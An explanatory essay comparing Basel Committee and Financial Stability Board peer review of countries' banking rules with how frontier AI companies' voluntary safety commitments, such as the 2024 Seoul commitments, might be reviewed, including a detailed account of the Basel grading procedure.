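# Country-level peer review in banking regulation and the review of AI companies' safety commitments

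## Who makes the promise in banking, and who makes it in AI?

In international finance, peer review means that experts from some members of a group examine another member. Governments use it to check whether the others have adopted rules that all of them agreed to. In the programme with the most formal grades, a committee of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, sets minimum standards for banks and grades each member's rules against them. By contrast, the main international promises about the safety of artificial intelligence, which date from 2023 and 2024, were made by companies in their own names, including the "frontier developers" that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. No official body is responsible for grading those companies on what they signed. Whether a Basel-style review could fill that gap depends a good deal on who promised what in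 each case.

### From Basel to a bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to its *Organisation and governance*. A jurisdiction here is any country, territory or union with its own banking rules, so Hong Kong and the European Union each count as one. Every member is a central bank or an authority with formal responsibility for supervising banks, so no commercial bank belongs. The United Kingdom's members are the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority. The United States has four members, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

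The Committee's best-known standards concern capital. A capital ratio divides the funds a bank can use to absorb losses, mostly its shareholders' money, by its assets, with each asset weighted for risk. Under a minimum of 8%, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs at least €8 billion of capital. But a minimum agreed in Basel does not by itself bind any bank. The Committee has no formal authority above that of governments, and the Basel Committee's *Charter* states, "Its decisions do not have legal force."

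The Basel Committee's members commit to put its standards into their domestic rules by a date the Committee sets, and to undergo reviews of whether they have done so. Each jurisdiction then writes the standard into binding rules through its own procedure. It may go beyond the minimum, and where it cannot copy the text it should look for the closest equivalent. A supervisor, which is a public authority with legal power to examine an individual firm and make it change, then applies the domestic rules to banks. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority takes part in every step. It helps to agree the standard in Basel, writes rules for British banks and supervises the banks under those rules.

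Members of the Basel Committee make a political promise, which each jurisdiction's own rule-making turns into a legal duty on banks. Several features of the Committee make the promise more than a courtesy. The Committee decides by consensus, so no member has to implement a text it openly opposed. Its representatives are senior officials who, under the charter, "should have the authority to commit their institutions". They promise what their rules will contain and how they will supervise, which is largely within their own field of work.

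The record suggests that the method works, but slowly. The last parts of Basel III, the standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. At the end of September 2025, the Basel Committee found the revised credit-risk standard in force in around 80% of the 27 jurisdictions it counted, and the revised market-risk standard in nearly 40%. Most members had done most of what they promised, many of them well after the deadline, and the Committee had no legal power to make the others move faster.

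The Financial Stability Board (FSB) does a similar job across finance as a whole. The leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, set it up in April 2009 to coordinate financial reform. The *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts its membership at 70 institutions: finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, and 10 international organisations and standard-setting bodies, including the Basel Committee. Despite this reach, the FSB is small, with a secretariat of up to 40 people and expenses of about 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026, excluding office space.

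Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) have made much the same kind of promise. In the FSB (2012) charter, member jurisdictions commit to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews, but under Article 23 the charter is not intended "to create any legal rights or obligations". The FSB describes its instruments as "moral suasion and peer pressure". Private firms cannot join. Their only formal role in the plenary is to send representatives to particular sessions if the chair, after consulting the members, invites them. Peer pressure also has limits. In March 2026 the FSB (2026) announced that it would look into the causes of a slowdown in carrying out the G20 reforms.

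### From Seoul to a developer

In AI, the companies themselves made the promises from the start. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, with the testing "carried out in part by independent experts", and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. They would let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities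 and limits, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as "an important bridge to government action", with an executive order and legislation to follow. Neither fact sheet includes a way to check whether a company keeps its commitments.

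The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, are more exact and more international. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories. Nine have their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, shortly before the next summit in Paris. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

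Governments at Seoul signed separate documents. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' text, which lists ten countries and the European Union as signatories. China and the United Arab Emirates are not among them, though companies from both had signed the commitments. Zhipu.ai's signature therefore did not depend on the Chinese government's, which is hard to imagine in the Basel arrangement.

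AGORA's copy of the companies' text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They commit to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (paragraph I). They also commit to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), and say what they will do if a model reaches them (IV). In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also commit to keep investing in their ability to do this (V). The second outcome is accountability, for which the companies commit to adhere to the first five paragraphs and assign people and resources to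 the work (VI). The third is transparency towards outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

One duty had a deadline: each company was to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, and many did. A safety framework describes which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do when they appear. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve published policies in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR (2025) had earlier noted that IBM and Samsung published similar documents.

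The wording of paragraph VIII matters most to anyone who wants to review the companies. It commits each company to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its framework, and "their adherence to that framework". Because of the words "if at all", a company must disclose whether and how outsiders take part, but it does not have to involve them. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy the commitment by publishing a statement that no outsider checks its adherence.

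Paragraph VII is somewhat more useful to a reviewer. Companies are to be publicly open about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. When details are too sensitive to publish, companies "should still share" them with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. This provision leaves room for an official assessor, meaning a public body, or one it appoints, with a mandate to judge a named company against a stated standard. However, it does not create one, and "as appropriate" leaves open who decides when companies should share.

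A further difficulty, with no close parallel in Basel, is that the Seoul text commits companies to have thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are, with "input from trusted actors" that include home governments as appropriate. The Basel Committee's capital standard, by contrast, contains a number that is the same for every jurisdiction. The Seoul text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold too vague to test would fall short. But two companies could both comply fully with very different thresholds, and either could later change its approach if it published the change and its reasons. A checklist on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, marks paragraphs V and VI as "too meta to evaluate". It makes a similar point about the rest, saying that where the thresholds lie and whether the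 mitigations suffice are crucial, but hard to evaluate or write into a commitment.

Several people who welcomed the commitments expected regulation to follow. In the British government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote that the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. There was already some reason for caution. At the Bletchley Park summit six months before, four major developers had agreed to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough,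 the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A single press report about one promise is thin evidence of how companies behave in general, but it does show that the public learned of the possible lapse from journalists.

### Four kinds of review

In a proposal to review AI companies, "review" could mean any of several activities. They differ in who examines the companies, what standard the examiner uses and what happens if the result is bad.

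Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) review one another as equals. In the country reviews the FSB has run since 2010, members examine one jurisdiction's financial policies and often what its authorities have done about earlier advice from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Undergoing these reviews is a condition of membership, according to the FSB's *Peer Reviews*, but the reviewers cannot order the country to do anything.

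Supervision means using public power over a firm. When examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency find that an American bank manages its risks badly, the office can require the bank to correct the problems.

An audit ends in a professional opinion. The FSB, for example, must have its own accounts audited. PwC's *Report of the auditor to the Plenary on the financial statements 2025/2026* (2026) states that PwC is independent of the FSB, names the auditing standards the firm followed, and concludes that the accounts give "a true and fair view" under international accounting standards. PwC claims "reasonable assurance", which it explains as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee that an audit will catch every material misstatement, meaning any error large enough to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. If PwC had found such an error and the FSB had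 left it in, PwC could have qualified its opinion but could not have made the FSB correct the accounts.

In AI, a compliance review checks whether a company follows its own framework or commitments. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each major model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The reviewer would ask for the test record, compare its date with the release date, and check that the model tested was the model released. The method resembles an audit's, but there is a large difference in who writes the standard. PwC judged the FSB's accounts by accounting standards that the FSB had not written. A developer largely writes the framework by which a compliance review would judge it, so a company that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

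Reviewing a developer also requires a different kind of evidence. Under Basel, a jurisdiction mainly promises to adopt certain rules. Rules are public, so an assessor can compare the national text with the Basel text and look for shortfalls. A developer makes promises about tests, security measures and decisions inside the company, and most of the evidence stays there unless the company shares it or a law requires it to. Some jurisdictions have begun to pass such laws, but the Seoul commitments do not depend on them and also apply to companies whose home governments have none.

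The Basel reviewers can concentrate on a country's rules because a supervisor in that country is responsible for finding out what the banks do. The supervisor can demand a bank's records and make it change course. It is less clear what a review of AI companies would rely on.

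## How does the Basel Committee grade a country?

The Basel Committee has reviewed its members' banking rules since 2012 under the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). To track timing, members report their progress on each standard, and the Committee publishes the results. According to the Committee, at the end of September 2026 three quarters of its member jurisdictions had published rules for all the Basel III standards due in January 2023, and 47% had finished putting them into effect. To assess content, officials from other members compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, look for deviations (points on which the rules fall short of it) and propose a grade.

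The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure for two rounds of assessments now under way. One covers the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total exposures without weighting them for risk. The other covers the Committee's changes between 2017 and 2020 to how banks calculate risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the ordinary capital ratio. Each assessment takes about a year.

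### Preparation

The jurisdiction assesses itself first. The Committee's Secretariat gives the authorities a table to complete 12 to 14 months before publication, and they return it six to eight months before publication. They also describe the kinds of legal instrument they use and how these rank. Self-assessment saves time because the authorities know their own law best, and it lets them start collecting data from banks early. But it also means that the party with the most at stake makes the first assessment, which is one reason the assessors go through the rules again themselves.

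The Committee's Secretary General chooses a Team Leader, typically a Committee member or an official of similar seniority. The Secretariat consults the leader and then picks the assessors from a roster of regulatory and supervisory experts at member and observer organisations. It looks for assessors who together can cover every part of the standard, come from different regions and, where possible, can read the rules in the original language. A team on risk-weighted assets typically has six assessors besides the leader and assesses one jurisdiction. A leverage-ratio team typically has four and assesses several at once. The Committee expects all its members to provide people for this work.

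The Team Leader and the jurisdiction then agree on a scoping note, which lists the standards to assess, the timetable and a sample of banks. These banks should normally hold at least 60% of the assets, including off-balance-sheet commitments, of all banks in the jurisdiction that are subject to the standard. The sample should include the internationally active banks, for which Basel standards are mainly meant, and represent the different types of bank in the country. The assessors later use these banks' figures to estimate how much each deviation matters, so if a lenient rule mostly benefits banks outside the sample, its effect will look small. Because the jurisdiction helps choose the sample, the Secretariat may recommend which banks to include, to avoid selection bias.

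Some Basel standards leave a choice to national authorities. The assessment report describes how a jurisdiction has used that discretion, but the assessors do not grade it.

### Reading the rules

The assessors first need to know which documents count. Binding laws and regulations do. According to the Basel Committee, a guideline can also count if it is public, if banks and supervisors treat it as binding, if a court would probably uphold it, and if ignoring it has the same practical consequences as breaking a law. Advice that banks are free to disregard does not count, even if it closely follows the Basel text.

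Two assessors cover each area. The primary assessor compares the national rules with the Basel standard line by line and flags anything that is not clearly compliant. The second assessor reviews the list and considers which entries to remove. Suppose the Basel text tells banks to deduct a certain item from capital, while the national rule never allows them to count it. The wording differs but the capital figure is the same, so the second assessor would probably remove the entry. The Committee calls this principle "substance over form".

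This division of work is better at removing trivial findings than at catching missed ones, because the second assessor does not normally reread all the national rules. If the primary assessor overlooks a deviation and the jurisdiction did not report it in its self-assessment, the final report could well omit it. Instructing the primary assessor to flag anything doubtful lowers that risk but does not remove it.

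The team sends the jurisdiction the list of preliminary deviations and asks for explanations and data. It then discusses the findings with the regulators and supervisors, sometimes on a visit. It may also meet finance ministries, rating agencies and banks, and it can meet the banks without their supervisors present. These conversations help the team understand how the jurisdiction adopted the standard and judge how much a deviation matters when there are no figures. They do not cover the conduct of particular banks.

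About three months before publication, the jurisdiction receives the draft report with preliminary grades. The cut-off date, the last day on which a correction can count towards the grade, follows soon afterwards. A new rule must be final by then, so a published draft or a minister's promise is not enough. A correction still counts if the authorities give banks a short period to adjust to it, in principle no more than six months.

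A correction made after the cut-off date does not change the published findings, so a government has a reason to act during the assessment. But in the Committee's illustrative timetable, the draft grades arrive at most about a month before the cut-off, and few countries can write and adopt a banking rule in a month. The list of preliminary deviations is a more useful warning because it can reach the authorities up to three months sooner. If that is still too late, the jurisdiction can ask for a delay, ordinarily of no more than a quarter. The Team Leader must then consider whether the planned change would be legally binding and make banks materially safer, and whether there is a good local reason why it could not come sooner.

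A 2023 assessment of Switzerland gives an idea of how the time is divided. It covered the rules on large exposures, which limit how much a bank can have at risk with one borrower or a group of connected borrowers. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme* report, the Swiss supervisor FINMA worked on its self-assessment from January to May, the assessment phase lasted from May to October, and the review phase took place in November. Anyone who wanted to change the findings had much more time during the assessment than during the review.

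### Who stays out of which decision

The Basel Committee has several rules to keep people out of decisions in which they have a stake. Assessors must be independent of the jurisdiction they assess. Their draft goes to a Review Team, usually of three or four people, including a senior member of the Secretariat. The reviewers must be independent of both the jurisdiction and the assessors, because their job is to question the assessors' work. They check whether the grades are proportionate to the deviations, supported by the analysis, and consistent with how earlier assessments treated similar deviations.

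The Secretariat's Head of Basel III Implementation stays off the Review Team for a different reason. This official liaises between the assessors and the jurisdiction during the assessment and helps both with technical questions, so a place on the team would mean reviewing a case he or she had helped to shape.

The Policy and Standards Group, which maintains the assessment method, receives the draft report without the grades, as the Committee decided in 2012 and 2014. The group discusses the draft only when there is a question about the method or about what a Basel standard means. The Committee gives no reason in the Handbook for leaving out the grades, but doing so probably lets members settle a point of interpretation without arguing over a particular grade.

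Disagreements that the teams and the jurisdiction cannot resolve may go to a Peer Review Board, which consists of the Committee's chair, the co-chairs of the Policy and Standards Group and the Secretary General. A separate board takes over only if more than one of them has a conflict of interest.

The Basel Committee approves the report by consensus. The assessed jurisdiction may comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. If other members still disagree at the end, the report records the minority view in a footnote, so a lone objector apparently cannot prevent publication.

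These rules deal with conflicts over a particular case. They do less about an interest that all members share. Each will be assessed in turn, so each might prefer a tradition of mild grading. Publication gives some protection against that. The report names the assessors and reviewers and includes the jurisdiction's reply. It also lists even the deviations that the team considers immaterial, and the team must explain why it considers them so. The assessors must consider the jurisdiction's comments and be ready to explain how they handled them, but the Committee instructs them not to let the report become "a matter of negotiation".

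After publication, the jurisdiction does not have to change the rules in question, but if it does, it must tell the Secretariat and can ask for a better grade. The Secretariat checks the new rules and makes a recommendation, and if the Committee agrees, an updated report appears beside the original. The more serious deviations also go on a list for the next assessment team, which usually reviews them again even when it is assessing a different standard. That second review can raise a grade, or lower it if, for example, banks have moved into a business that a lenient rule favours.

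### From deviations to a grade

The Basel Committee gives one of four grades to each component of a standard and to the jurisdiction's implementation of the standard as a whole. Rules are "compliant" if there are no deviations, or if the deviations taken together have no impact on financial stability or on the "international level playing field", which means fair competition between banks from different countries. They are "largely compliant" if the impact is limited, "partially non-compliant" if it is significant and "non-compliant" if it is severe. The lowest grade also applies when a jurisdiction has not adopted the standard.

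Until 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". In October that year the Basel Committee announced a change to make the order of the grades clearer. A reader who did not know the scale could take "materially non-compliant" to be worse than "non-compliant". The word "partially" removes that ambiguity, and it also sounds milder. Press releases now have to state where a grade stands on the scale, for example that it is "one notch below the highest overall grade".

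Deviations are common. The Basel Committee's *Review of all members' implementation of the LCR completed* (2017) reports that assessors found more than 200 across the membership in a round of assessments that finished in October 2017. The LCR, or Liquidity Coverage Ratio, is a rule on how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must hold. The grade depends less on the number of deviations than on their materiality, or how much they matter in practice.

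To judge materiality, the assessors divide deviations into those they can quantify and those they cannot. For a quantifiable deviation, they get figures from the sample banks and calculate what each bank's ratio would be if the national rule matched the Basel text. The difference between that ratio and the bank's ratio under the national rule is the effect of the deviation. If they cannot get the exact figures, they look for a substitute, such as how much of the affected asset the banks hold or how many banks are in the affected line of business.

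Other deviations, such as weak requirements on who inside a bank approves its risk models, cannot be expressed as a ratio, so the assessors rely on judgement. The Basel Committee tells them to consider how many banks the deviation affects and what type they are, whether a provision is missing entirely or only in part, and how the deviation affects the quality of banks' risk management or investors' ability to discipline banks.

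The assessors also have to look ahead. A lenient rule on an asset that the country's banks hardly own does no harm today, but it could do a lot of harm if they started buying that asset. The team therefore asks whether a deviation has a reasonable chance of becoming important within three years under realistic scenarios, and it should lean towards caution when unsure. It must not assume the government will have changed the rule by then, even if the change is already planned.

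For the overall grade, the assessors calculate the effect of correcting all of a country's deviations together, because deviations that have no effect individually can have one in combination. This can happen with the output floor, one of the new standards under assessment. Large banks may calculate their risk-weighted assets with their own models, but the floor prevents the total from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's models give €75 billion and its country's version of the standard formulas gives €95 billion. The floor is then €68.9 billion and does not affect the bank. Now suppose the country's formulas contain two deviations, each of which takes €8 billion off the total. Correcting either one would raise the floor to €74.7 billion, which is still below €75 billion, so each deviation looks harmless when the assessors examine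 it alone. Correcting both would raise the floor to €80.5 billion and increase the bank's risk-weighted assets by about 7%.

When it grades a jurisdiction, the Committee does not let a strict rule in one area, such as mortgages, make up for a weak rule in another, such as derivatives. The report may list the stricter rules in an annex.

To reach the overall grade, the team first sets a preliminary grade based on the total of the quantifiable deviations. It then considers the non-quantifiable ones, which can lower that grade but not raise it. Next it compares the result with the component grades. The overall grade should be no more than one notch above the worst of these, but the Committee calls this a "soft expectation", and a team can depart from it if it explains why. Finally, the team checks that the overall grade fits its definition.

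According to the law firm CMS's *BIS* (2013), the Basel Committee graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant overall in 2013, although three of the 14 components were largely compliant, one grade lower. The other 11 were compliant.

The Committee also lists a jurisdiction as non-compliant by default if it has not published final rules for all the relevant components by a set date. The date is 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio and 1 January 2028 for risk-weighted assets. This prevents a government from avoiding a bad grade by having no rules to assess. Once the jurisdiction publishes its rules, the entry changes to "to be determined" until the assessment is complete.

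India's central bank was late in aligning its leverage ratio rules with the 2017 Basel standard. It published the revised rules on 23 October 2026 (Business Standard, *RBI revises bank leverage ratio norms, new framework effective April 2027*, 2026). On a literal reading of the Handbook, a country that first published a complete set of rules on that day would have had the default grade for almost ten months.

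A country deviates from the Basel text if it gives its banks longer to adjust than the text allows, but the assessors measure the effect of that deviation as of a set date. Relief that has expired by then should do little harm to the grade, even if banks had it for years.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a team assesses a country's leverage-ratio rules. The banks in the sample have €50 billion of capital and, under the national rules, €1,000 billion of exposures, so their combined leverage ratio is 5%.

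| Component | What the assessors find | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, application and calculation | No deviations | Compliant |
| Exposure measurement | Banks leave out €15 billion of unused credit lines and €5 billion of derivatives | Largely compliant |
| Buffer for the largest global banks | No deviations | Compliant |
| Disclosure | Banks publish their ratio once a year, with year-end figures only | Partially non-compliant |

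The two deviations in exposure measurement are quantifiable. If the national rules followed the Basel text, exposures would be €1,020 billion and the ratio would be about 4.9%. The team considers this fall of 0.1 percentage points limited, so it grades the component largely compliant.

The disclosure deviations differ from the others because correcting them would not change any bank's ratio. The Basel standard requires banks to disclose ratios based on daily averages of certain short-term loans against securities, as well as on quarter-end values. Without the averages, a bank could shrink those loans for the last day of the period and look safer than it usually is. Investors in this country see a figure once a year and cannot tell whether it is typical. The team judges the effect on market discipline significant and grades the component partially non-compliant.

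For the overall grade, the team starts with the quantifiable deviations, which reduce the ratio from 5% to 4.9%. This suggests "largely compliant". The disclosure deviations could lower the grade, but the team keeps it because it judges that they barely affect the banks' capital and have a limited impact on the country's rules as a whole. The worst component is partially non-compliant, so the overall grade should be no higher than "largely compliant", and it is within that limit. The team checks the definition once more and proposes "largely compliant".

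If exposure measurement had been perfect, three of the four components would have had the top grade and the first step would have suggested "compliant", but the disclosure component would normally still have limited the overall grade to "largely compliant". Requiring a minimum leverage ratio of 4%, where Basel requires 3%, would not have helped. A final rule on quarterly disclosure that included the missing averages would have helped if the country had issued it before the cut-off date.

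Another team might decide from the same facts that the disclosure deviations had a significant impact overall and propose "partially non-compliant", which would not be a mistake under the procedure. The Handbook sets no numerical boundary between grades, such as counting a fall of 0.1 percentage points as limited and a fall of 0.5 as significant. Assessors compare each deviation with those in earlier reports, and the Review Team checks that they have done so, which makes past assessments work rather like precedents in a court. If there were a published boundary, a government could design its rules to just meet it. But without one, a jurisdiction cannot calculate its grade in advance, and outsiders have to read the team's reasoning to know whether the grade was fair.

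### The latest grades and the timetable

The previous round covered the rules on large exposures and the Net Stable Funding Ratio, which requires banks to fund long-term lending from sources that are unlikely to dry up. It began in 2018 and ended with reports on Türkiye in April 2025 and the United Kingdom in December 2025. The United Kingdom was largely compliant with both standards, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists reports from this round for every member except Russia.

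On 13 October 2026 the Committee published its first six assessments of leverage-ratio rules, completing its first cross-country round on that standard. Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland were compliant, and Canada and the United Kingdom were largely compliant, according to *Schweiz erfüllt Regulierungsstandards für Bankenmindestkapital vollständig*, a news agency report on cash.ch. None of the six fell into the lower half of the scale, but the assessments of the United States, the European Union and China are still to come.

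The Basel Committee expects to publish the remaining reports as follows.

| Expected publication | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2026 | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom (published in October) | Hong Kong |
| Second quarter of 2027 | China, European Union, Indonesia, United States | |
| Last quarter of 2027 | Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa, Türkiye | Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
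| Second quarter of 2028 | Hong Kong, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Saudi Arabia |
| Last quarter of 2028 | | Australia, Canada, Indonesia, United Kingdom |
| Second quarter of 2029 | | European Union, Switzerland, United States |
| Last quarter of 2029 | | Argentina, Brazil, China, India |
| Second quarter of 2030 | | Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye |

The standards on risk-weighted assets were due to take effect in January 2023, and the last grades will arrive more than seven years after that. The delay is partly because many members were late with their rules and partly because the reviews are slow. In each review, six experts on loan from other authorities read the rules line by line, and 19 jurisdictions are on the timetable.

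A grade describes a country's rules, not how its banks apply them. Assessors collect figures from banks to estimate the effect of a deviation from the Basel text, but they do not require any where the rules match it. A country could therefore be graded compliant even if its banks applied the rules carelessly. The Basel Committee states in the Handbook that if a regulation is compliant, the assessors are "not expected to verify the actual implementation by banks".

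## Who checks what the Basel grades leave out?

Other reviewers look at what the Basel Committee does not grade, including how well the authorities supervise banks and what the banks do. Under their mandates, these reviewers differ a good deal in what they examine, what they publish and whether they can require changes.

| Reviewer | What they examine | What they produce | Can they order changes? |
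|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Financial Stability Board | One or two policy areas in a country, or one policy area across all members | Public findings and recommendations | No |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank | A country's financial system, including how it supervises banks | Recommendations and, in some assessments, grades for each principle of supervision | No |
| National supervisors | Individual banks | Findings and orders, mostly confidential | Yes |
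| Basel Committee, in occasional studies | How banks calculate risk-weighted assets | Public comparisons that leave out the banks' names | No |

### Reviews without grades

Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) review one another and publish the results, but they do not grade countries as the Basel Committee does. In its Handbook for peer reviews, the FSB (2017) says that a review will not "assign assessment grades", because the IMF and World Bank already have a procedure for that. Country reviews end in findings and recommendations, and the FSB explains on its website that they do not assess compliance with international financial standards.

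An FSB committee on standards implementation chooses the topics for country reviews. It plans about three reviews a year, so each jurisdiction is reviewed roughly every eight years, typically on one or two topics. The committee gives priority to G20 reforms where a country is known to be weak and that nobody else monitors adequately. It can also follow up on important IMF advice or choose something timely, such as a major national reform. The FSB's Secretariat consults the country and IMF staff before the committee decides.

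This makes a country review much narrower than its name suggests. The report includes a table on the country's progress with other G20 reforms, but the country fills it in and the reviewers do not evaluate it. A serious weakness outside the chosen topics could therefore go unexamined for years.

The team usually has three to five members, including a leader who sits on the FSB's plenary or holds a similarly senior post. The other members come from national authorities and international bodies, and the chair of the standards committee picks them for expertise, independence of judgement and regional balance. Each expert should expect five or six weeks of full-time work over six to nine months, paid for by their own employer. The FSB does not generally consider consultants suitable for this work.

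An FSB team's main source is a questionnaire, which the country has two months to answer. The team also reads laws and earlier assessments and makes a short visit, during which it can meet banks and other market participants only if the country agrees. Basel assessors can meet banks without supervisors present, so an FSB team probably depends more on the authorities' own account.

The Secretariat leads the drafting of a report of about 15 pages. Where appropriate, the report should distinguish a country that lacks the staff or legislation to carry out a reform from one that is unwilling to. The authorities can correct factual errors and respond to the analysis.

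The standards committee then discusses the draft, which members receive at least two weeks in advance. The country under review attends even if it has no seat on the committee, and it may speak before the discussion starts. The FSB considers this peer discussion a key part of the review. The plenary approves the final text by consensus, which here means that members look for compromises but no single jurisdiction can block what a clear majority supports. A country may ask the plenary to delete highly market-sensitive information, such as confidential details about a weak bank, but political embarrassment alone is not grounds for removing a passage.

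One or two years later, the country sends the committee a short progress note. If it is falling behind, the FSB can increase the pressure in stages. The chair might write to the country, the plenary might discuss the matter with it, or the FSB might publish the plenary's concerns on its website. The Handbook does not provide for fines or other legal penalties.

Thematic reviews examine one policy area across the whole membership and look for weaknesses that several countries share. They need a larger team, typically seven or eight people, and nine to twelve months. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB seeks views on public sector backstop funding mechanisms in bank resolution* (2026), the FSB announced one in February 2026 on public backstop funding, the temporary public money that can support the orderly handling of a failing bank. An earlier review covered money market funds, which hold short-term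 debt and which many investors treat like cash. According to Finadium, the reviewers recommended that countries with tools such as minimum liquidity requirements consider whether to recalibrate them.

Thematic reviewers sometimes send questionnaires to firms. If they need confidential information, the national authorities collect it, and the FSB receives firms' names only when the review cannot achieve its aims without them. In some countries the authorities may first need the firm's consent. Even when a review involves firms, its purpose is to learn how a policy works across countries, and the recommendations go mainly to governments and regulators.

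The FSB is now reviewing its own monitoring at the request of the G20, under its former chair Randal Quarles. In an interim report in October 2025, it found that countries had not implemented the main reforms of the previous 15 years fully, on time and consistently (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). According to A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report*, this was despite active monitoring by the FSB and the standard-setting bodies. Reviews and recommendations have therefore not been enough to get all the reforms done, though countries might have done even less without the reviews.

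### Judging the supervisors

The IMF and World Bank come closer to checking supervisors' daily work through the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which a visiting team studies a country's financial system, its weak points and its regulation. The FSB says its members have committed to undergo an assessment every five years, and it expects them to publish the reports. FSB country reviews take place between these assessments.

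For banks, the IMF and World Bank use the Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, another Basel Committee standard. The Committee last revised the 29 principles in 2024. The first 13 cover the supervisor's powers, independence, methods and cooperation with foreign authorities. The other 16 cover what supervisors should require of banks, from good governance to the management of particular risks.

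In a full assessment, the assessors grade the country on each principle, using a four-step scale similar to the one in the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). To get a good grade, a country needs both good laws and evidence that its authorities use them. Suppose a law allows the supervisor to make a risky bank hold extra capital. The assessors would want to know when the supervisor last did that, how long it waited after finding the problem, and whether it had enough qualified staff to find such problems. They interview officials and bankers and look at examples of the supervisor's work.

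An assessment of this kind could detect that a country has excellent rules but timid supervisors, which an RCAP team would not be looking for. It still has large gaps. A bank can change a lot in the five years between assessments, and the assessors examine the system of supervision without inspecting every bank. The IMF may also choose a narrower, ungraded review of selected topics instead of assessing all 29 principles. If the assessors conclude that a supervisor is too slow, they can only recommend that it act faster.

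### Inside a bank

The supervisor is the only one of these reviewers with legal power over a bank. National laws differ, but under the Core Principles a supervisor should have full access to a bank's board, managers, staff and records. It should also receive regular figures on matters such as capital, liquidity, large loans and losses, and be able to check them on the bank's premises. An examiner might read a sample of loan files, test whether the bank recognises bad loans promptly, and ask the board why it accepted a particular risk.

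If the examiner finds a problem, the supervisor can begin by privately asking the bank to fix it. The supervisor should also be able to require more capital than the general minimum, stop the bank from paying dividends, restrict its business, replace its managers and, in the end, withdraw its licence. These powers matter most for risks that a ratio does not capture. For example, the Basel standards set no minimum capital requirement for the risk that a change in interest rates will hurt a bank's ordinary lending and investments, but leave it to supervisory review and disclosure.

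Supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, partly because depositors who learned that examiners were worried about a bank might withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. Secrecy also makes it easier for a bank to share bad news with its supervisor. But it means outsiders usually cannot tell whether the supervisor is doing its job until something goes wrong, which is one reason the IMF and World Bank assessments are useful.

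A bank that operates in several countries has several supervisors. The home supervisor, in the country where the group has its head office, oversees the whole group, and host supervisors oversee its local operations. The Swiss authority FINMA was Credit Suisse's home supervisor, and British and American authorities supervised its businesses in their countries.

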